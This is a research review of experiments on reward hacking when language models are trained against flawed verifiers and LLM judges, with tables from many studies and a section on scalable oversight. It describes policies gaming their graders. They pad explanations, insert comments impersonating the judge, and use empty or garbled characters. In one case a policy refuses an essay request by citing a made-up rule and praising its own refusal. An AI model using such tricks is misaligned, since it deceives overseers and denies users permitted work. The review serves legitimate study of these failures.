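Guaranteeing a reward for the word "Certainly" caused a plateau, while doing the same for "python" caused a collapse. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what else the policy does when it uses each word. A model that opens with "Certainly" usually still solves the sum normally, whereas one that writes "python" tends to produce code it can't run.

They measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature t, which is the average advantage that answers with the feature would have under gold labels:

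$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that show the feature, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$ when a correct verifier assigns the rewards. In a group of one correct answer and three wrong ones, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the feature appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage in this group is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. If it appears in two wrong answers instead, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it appears in all four answers, its conditional advantage is zero, because it does not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

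To test the explanation, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B in many runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the blind spot. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the main outcomes.

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while calculating |
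| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while calculating |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To calculate without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions endlessly |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even when they were less common, because they spread along with correct answers. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and the policy then learned almost as well as with a correct verifier.

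A developer could not have predicted these results from J. All four verifiers accepted every correct answer, and when training began at most about 15% of wrong answers contained the phrase, so J started at roughly 0.85 or higher. Yet training with one of these verifiers left the policy unable to do the task. The same model reached 87.4% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random and so had a J of only 0.5. The verifier that rejected English started with a J near zero but only delayed learning.

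The initial frequency probably matters because a policy that rarely uses the phrase can settle on correct answers first, as Shang and colleagues' theorem implies. Once nearly all its answers are correct, using the phrase can't raise its reward further. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a simplified simulation whose results fit this account. Accuracy rose throughout the recorded training when 10% of the initially accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the start when 50% were wrong.

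The same verifier error can therefore affect policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that ruined the other models didn't harm it. But it did worse than the others when the verifier accepted near misses. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, probably because it could already get close to the right answer and gained nothing from being rewarded for that.

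The exploit's reliability also matters. When "python" got wrong answers accepted only 80% of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This makes sense because a wrong answer with the word then earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. A policy that can get more than half of the sums right without the word does better by leaving it out.

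These experiments provide little evidence about very rare features, because even the rarest phrases appeared in about one answer in twenty. Known ways of fooling language-model judges can be much rarer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found only 19 examples of 14 such patterns in 174,760 answers from an untrained model.

A rare or unhelpful feature may also spread late instead of disappearing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks. The reward was a language-model judge's score plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings.

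For each feature, the researchers divided the odds of finding it in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a poor one. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words had a ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. Exploitation began at step 301 for a favoured format, which had a ratio of 0.86, and at step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. The three exploited features on health questions showed the same order. Six runs is a small sample, but the results support the idea that features spread sooner when they are more common in good answers.

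Self-praise also did the most damage. It lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 before training to 23.7, while training without any bonus raised it to 33.3. Self-praise therefore came to dominate even though it was associated with poor answers. The form of the reward may explain why the result differed for "let me verify". A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a correct answer no extra reward for containing the phrase, whereas a bonus raises the reward for even an excellent answer. The length of training may also matter, since Egashira and colleagues stopped their phrase runs after at most 300 steps.

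### Fewer errors, worse training

In the tolerance experiments, the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept near misses on only one side, either above or below. This verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that the original did, so it made fewer errors, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo.

Suppose the correct sum is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy that can only estimate the sum doesn't need to be precise, but it has the best chance of a reward if it aims for 100. If the verifier accepts only answers from 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, so the policy is rewarded for overestimating.

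This result rules out a threshold for J, accuracy, or any other measure that always improves when a verifier makes fewer errors of the same kind. Any such measure would rank these two verifiers in the wrong order.

### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A developer may be able to afford correct verdicts some of the time, for example from experts or a much more expensive model. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by replacing the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. When the faulty verifier alone would have caused a plateau, using the correct one every tenth step allowed the model to reach most of the performance it would have lost, but later. When the faulty verifier alone would have caused a collapse, using the correct one every tenth step only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

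The policy usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty verifier, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the training steps it graded taught the policy nothing, and the policy learned arithmetic from the remaining steps. This remedy takes little effort for a plateau. Fixing a collapse requires grading half of all training answers correctly, and a developer who can do that has little reason to use the faulty verifier for the other half.

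Labels may help more if they target wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested its audit method on a task in which a model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% achieved by auditing all of them.

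This result is encouraging, but it comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a single, very obvious loophole. It also doesn't show that audits are more efficient than occasional correct steps, because the two studies used different tasks.

The paper also proves that a monitor needs some outside information to detect whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in a world where some are wrong, training produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both. A monitor that sees only this record cannot tell the two worlds apart.

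### Degraded verifiers and an exact checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a task with graded scores. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, had to explain why a computer system's access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and a program could identify exactly which ones determined the decision. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and left out the rest.

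The researchers trained the model against several degraded versions of this checker while the exact version scored every answer in the background. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model started at 73.1, and training with the exact checker raised it to an average of 87.1. They later repeated most of the runs with different training software. For each run, the table shows how many points lower the model scored with a degraded checker than with the exact one. It also shows how often each degraded checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half.

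| What the degraded verifier does | Pairs ranked wrongly | Points lost, first software | Points lost, second software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats some related features as the same | 4% | 2.7, 6.5 | 1.0, 1.9 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 7% | −0.3, 3.1 | −0.6, −1.3 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 9% | 0.6 | |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 8% | 5.1 | 2.4, 0.1 |
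| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19% | 19.3, 22.3 | 1.8, 1.2 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 35% | 23.0 | 7.1, 6.8 |
| Checks only that no needed feature is missing | 19% | 17.9 | 12.2 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice for the decision | 21% | 20.4, 23.2 | 8.3, 9.3 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 15.8 | 1.9, 9.4 |

The verifiers in the first three rows did little or no harm, although their scores were sometimes far from the truth. Under the incomplete rules, for example, explanations scored 31 to 38 points too low at the end of training. But these verifiers still usually gave the better of two explanations the higher score, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking. The language-model result comes from one run, so it is weak evidence that such judges are safe for this task.

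The two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features were exploitable. An explanation that cites everything can't leave out anything important, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one late example, it cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The word count didn't increase, so a developer who watched only length would have missed the problem. In one run with the sufficiency check, training raised the verifier's own score to 94.0 but lowered the true score from 73.1 to 66.7.

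The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The model almost always stated the decision correctly, so the verifier gave all its explanations full marks. In the first run, 137 of 150 steps produced no update. Most of the 15.8-point loss came from the model failing to improve rather than losing abilities it already had.

These results support the claim that ranking matters more than exact scores, but they are less clear about whether patterned errors are worse than random ones. With the first software, misreading 15% of features at random caused about as large a loss as the sufficiency check, which ranked a similar share of pairs wrongly. With the second, the random errors caused a loss of less than 2 points, while the sufficiency check still caused a loss of more than 8. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that overrate explanations do more harm than those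 that underrate them, 2.3 times as much with the first software. But that figure is adjusted for steps without an update, and the difference is less clear in the raw losses.

The size of the damage also remains unexplained. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten runs with the second software, but by only 1.7 to 9.6 points. Varying the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and other factors did not explain the larger losses in the first set of runs. Researchers can therefore use a verifier's design to predict what kind of failure will occur much better than how severe it will be.

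### From built-in errors to real ones

Because the runs in these experiments differ mainly in the verifier, a consistent difference in results shows that the verifier caused it. But the researchers chose the blind spots, so the experiments can't show how often real verifiers have such flaws, or how often a policy would find them.

Audits confirm that real errors follow patterns. For rule-based mathematics checkers, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) attributes most failures to trivial formatting, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) describes checkers that reject correct answers more often in some languages than in others, a milder form of the error made by the verifier that rejected English. Both patterns are false rejections, which mostly caused delays in the experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a pattern of false acceptances, in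 a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger.

Even systematic false acceptances need not be exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming problems from MBPP, using either the benchmark's real tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about 105 per problem. The original tests regularly accepted programs that failed the larger set, which raised the average training reward by 8.4 points. On new problems, though, the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points, and the data made a true loss of more than 0.75 points from using the original tests unlikely.

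The false acceptances did not become more common during training, even in a follow-up twice as long. Zhang checked all 2,821 of them and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs, while many of the rest had failed because of faults in the larger test set. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

The effect may have been small because each weak test accepted a different wrong program, so no single habit worked across problems, whereas "Python" worked on every sum. A language-model judge could be closer to the "Python" case, because a phrase or style that sways it on one question may also sway it on the next.

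## Experiments with judges of different size and skill

A developer who uses a language model as the overseer can choose its size but not its blind spots, and a larger model costs more to run. Several groups have trained policies against judges of different sizes to measure the benefit of using a larger one. Larger judges usually did less harm, but none of these studies found a size or an accuracy that is enough in general.

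### Reward model size and overoptimization

Most later work builds on the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human preferences were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so the researchers treated the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the large one.

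They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each question and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two simple curves fit the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

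R is the gain in true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is β times d. The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

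In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for all reward models, and β decreased smoothly with reward model size. Because β appears in an exponent, a modest reduction has a large effect. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the highest gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the policy can reach a KL divergence of 20 instead of 7 before its true score declines.

As long as β is positive, every reward model eventually does harm if the policy keeps optimizing against it. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. They argue that random errors can't explain the decline, and show that, under fairly mild assumptions, a reward model whose only fault was independent noise would overstate the policy's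 progress, but the true score would still keep rising.

The two smallest reward models barely beat chance and did not fit the trend, so the researchers left them out. The curves therefore don't show how bad a reward model can be before it is useless. Reward models of all sizes were close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them gained little.

Later studies extended this work to other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. In image generation, *RewardDance* (2025)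 reported that pictures improved as the reward model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

### Twelve pairs of judge and policy

The reward models in those studies were trained on the same standard later used to score the policy. Wang's judges were ordinary chat models with no training as judges. The full study used two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It covered 12 of the 16 possible pairs, with two to four runs each. The table lists the judges in order of their AUC before training. The FPR columns use the threshold at which a judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The late FPR is the average over steps 101 to 150.

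| Policy | Judge | AUC | Initial FPR | Late FPR | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (starts at 61%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 43% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 44% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 47% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 59% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 61% |
| | Gold labels | | | | 65% |
| 0.5B (starts at 33%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 9% |
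| | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 11% |
| | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 21% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 30% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 25% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 33% |
| | Gold labels | | | | 32% |

No judge clearly improved either policy on new problems. Gold labels didn't clearly improve the smaller policy either, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. The losses are easier to attribute to the judges, because the smaller policy's score stayed about the same with gold labels but fell from 33% to 2% with the OLMo-2 1B judge.

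Final accuracy closely followed the judge's initial AUC. Judges with an initial AUC below 0.77 lowered the policy's accuracy by about 15 to 31 points, those between 0.80 and 0.85 lowered it by 2 to 12, and those above 0.87 left it unchanged. On this task and with this recipe, a judge had to rank about seven in eight pairs correctly to avoid lowering the policy's accuracy within 150 steps.

When judges come from different developers, size predicts their resistance much less well than AUC does. With the smaller policy, the late FPR was 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. Among judges from the same developer, the larger one resisted better.

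Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted plain mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Every step before the last was right, and the judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, 127 first went wrong in the choice of method and 54 in the arithmetic. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strong Qwen judge as under the weak ones.

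A developer could easily have mistaken these runs for successes, because accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the larger policy's test accuracy had risen 23 points when it sampled its words at random, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most likely word. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently. Gold labels had the same effect early on, so the rise is weak evidence of the judge's quality.

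Wang also looked for a measurement, taken before training, that would predict how many wrong answers a judge would come to accept. Wang screened eight candidates on the first eight pairs. The best was the slope describing how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges with the smaller policy.

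The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, and AUC put all three pairs in the right order with about half the error. This is too little evidence to prefer AUC, because a random predictor would order three judges perfectly one time in six. The test does show how easily picking the best of several candidates on eight data points can produce a strong correlation. Zhang's audit of the weak MBPP tests predicted more successfully which false acceptances training would reward.

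### Stronger judges for code and open-ended answers

Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once against each of two such judges.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4 | 65.2 |
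| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Running the tests | 90.0 | 88.4 |

With the smaller judge, the policy peaked at step 39 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges were competent enough to improve on the untrained model, but that is a weak standard, since even uninformative test results had briefly taken the same policy to about 60. The policy trained with the smaller judge also ended well below the 80.6 reached when 40% of groups had their test results inverted at random.

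Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. This difference can't establish that false acceptances caused the damage, because each judge graded a different policy and precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. A fair comparison would have had both judges grade the same set of programs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak and a strong verifier on medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts to mention. The verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but took no part in training.

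The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Most of the weak verifier's mistakes were false acceptances, which made up 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its scientific ones. False acceptances made up about 5% of the strong verifier's verdicts.

At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which an answer had just begun to earn credit and counted the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel considered most of the policy's new credit undeserved. With the strong verifier, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

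Results on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, including accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

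Training with the strong verifier still didn't make the answers better overall. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers 86% of the time when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained policy's answers 78% of the time when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something and only 9% on criteria that penalized faults, so a verifier could apply them correctly and still reward an overlong answer. Using the strong verifier roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science, but no improvement in the verifier can remove the part of the loss that comes from the rubric.

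Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that does not require a stronger judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without it. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training verifier's score kept rising until about the end of each run, so it did not indicate when to stop. However, each setting had only one run.

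### The judge's skill or its gap to the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge strong enough. Some think a judge can oversee any policy that isn't much more capable than itself, while others think only the judge's own skill matters, whichever policy it grades. If the first view is right, a judge that works well today will become inadequate as policies improve, even if its own skill stays the same.

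The best experimental support for the gap view comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge itself could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level, soon passed it and peaked at 72.6%, which shows that a judge's feedback can train a policy to exceed the judge's own ability. Training on gold labels reached 77.3%.

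After the initial gain, accuracy fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Having the judge compare two solutions instead of grading one made the policy exploit the judge sooner.

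The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Kenton and colleagues conclude that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening a judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap between it and the policy, so either change could explain the result.

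Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build the gap into a mathematical model. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it checks and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{\,g/400}}$$

Here g is the system's rating lead over the overseer in a given game. A lead of 400 points leaves the overseer a 9% chance of winning. A model's rating in each game rises with its general capability, but stays flat where the model is too weak to play or can't get any better.

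When the overseen system leads the overseer by 400 points in general capability, the model's estimated success rates for oversight are 52% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10% in finding backdoors in code and 9% in a war game. These figures assume nested oversight, in which each system helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. The rates fall further for stronger systems, so the gap isn't the only thing that matters. The games involve no training on the overseer's verdicts, and an overseer that loses most contests might still supply a useful reward.

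Wang tried to separate the two views by comparing pairs in which they make different predictions. The study defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the policy's initial accuracy. The Qwen2.5 3B judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7B judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the gap decided, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, the FPR had covered 30% of the distance from its initial value to 1 by about step 17 with the 3B judge and step 45 with the 7B judge. A second comparison, between the 1.5B judge with the smaller policy and the 3B judge with the larger one, went the same way.

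Both comparisons count against a simple version of the gap view, but the 12 pairs together can't settle whether it is wrong. With only two policies, the second term of the formula takes only two values, so the gap is a rescaled AUC that drops by a fixed amount when the larger policy replaces the smaller. The final depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is too narrow because many pairs share a judge or a policy.

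The study also provides little evidence about a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case that worries supporters of the gap view. The one smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was about as skilled as its policy, and the policy exploited it no sooner than it exploited the 1.5B judge. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller one could not have done much worse than the larger one.

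AUC also depends on the policy being graded, not just on the judge's skill. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, perhaps because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. AUC therefore already includes part of any gap effect, so the two views are less distinct than they sound.

Studies that keep the judge fixed and change the policy test the effect of the gap between them more directly. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the weak verifier on medical questions. For all three, the share of wrongly earned new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. If the gap were decisive, the larger policies should have exploited the verifier more.

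For policies of this kind, the evidence favours the judge's own skill as the important factor. This may not hold for much more capable policies. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves could stop holding once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do. A better experiment would train several policies from one family against several judges, some of them clearly less capable than the policy, and repeat each pairing often enough to measure the difference.

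### Better on a fixed test, worse in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where picking the judge that does best on a test set fails. The study began with rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers because of how those answers were written. They rejected more when stronger models wrote the answers, so a fixed checker can get worse as the model being trained improves.

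The researchers then had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They used the model first as it was and then after fine-tuning it to recognize correct answers. The second and third columns of the table show how well the language model judged the rejected answers. The last column gives the average score of a 7-billion-parameter policy, at its best checkpoint, on six mathematics benchmarks.

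| Verifier used in training | Precision | Correct answers recovered | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | | 41.0 |
| Rules only | | | 55.0 |
| Rules plus off-the-shelf model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules plus fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier on both measures, but most of the benefit in training was lost because the policy learned to exploit the verifier. Empty characters or garbled text could fool the verifiers that write out their reasoning, whether or not they were fine-tuned. Verifiers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. A test set of ordinary answers contains few such tricks, so it can't be used to tell which verifiers will reward them.

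More training did not close the 2.3-point gap between the rules alone and the rules with the off-the-shelf model. The rules' false rejections therefore seem to have done more than cause the delay seen in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the rules could not parse any correct answer to some questions.

### Judges that reason

Judges that reason before giving a verdict usually do better on fixed tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such judges are also better for training. They used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the standard and had it score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters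 against these judges.

Training with any of the judges without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' study. The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, but only if they had first been trained to imitate the standard's written reasoning. In the table, agreement is 100 for identical scores and 0 for chance-level agreement.

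| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Policies' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

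The judges' agreement with the standard did not predict whether training succeeded. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the standard more than any other judge did, yet the policies still hacked it. The third and fourth judges had almost the same level of agreement, but one succeeded and the other failed.

The researchers read the best-scoring policy's answers and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for an essay about good habits, it refused and cited a made-up rule against writing essays. It then printed a marker suggesting that the response was over and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern. The judge used as the standard gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers added warnings about the trick to its instructions.

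The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded here by GPT-4.1, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy had started as Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model than either GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss-120b, so a judge can be fooled even when it is much more capable than the policy.

The reasoning judges had probably learned the standard's errors along with its reasoning, so an answer that fooled the judge also fooled the standard. These runs had the best scores in the study but were probably the worst for users. The same risk exists in every experiment that uses a model as the standard, including those of Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues, because a policy that exploits an error shared by the judge and the standard appears to improve.

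Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite about reasoning. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, and Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose the better of two. The standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it was correct 79% of the time. At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the standard more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating.

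When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had no special training. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained one, although they were less accurate. Increasing the judge's size helped more reliably, at least for direct judges, which kept producing better 4-billion-parameter policies even as they became larger than the policy.

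The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' study were trained only by reinforcement learning, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues also used a standard that gives a verdict without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues used one that reasons at length. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the standard were the most successful. They may have been better judges, or they may only have shared more of the standard's mistakes. Scores from the standard can't distinguish these explanations, and Raychev and colleagues' limited check with a different model as the standard was inconclusive.

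## Experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one

Few of the judges in the previous section were clearly weaker than the policies they graded. In research on weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model (the supervisor) labels a set of examples, and a stronger model (the student) trains on the labels. The student can't learn to fool the supervisor, because the labels exist before training starts, but it can learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task.

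### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard design for these experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps.

1. Train a small pretrained model on gold labels for half of the data, and have it label the other half. This is the supervisor.
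2. Train a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. Train the same large model on gold labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues summarized each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

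$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on gold labels. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
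| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | A chain of intermediate models helped, especially for large students |
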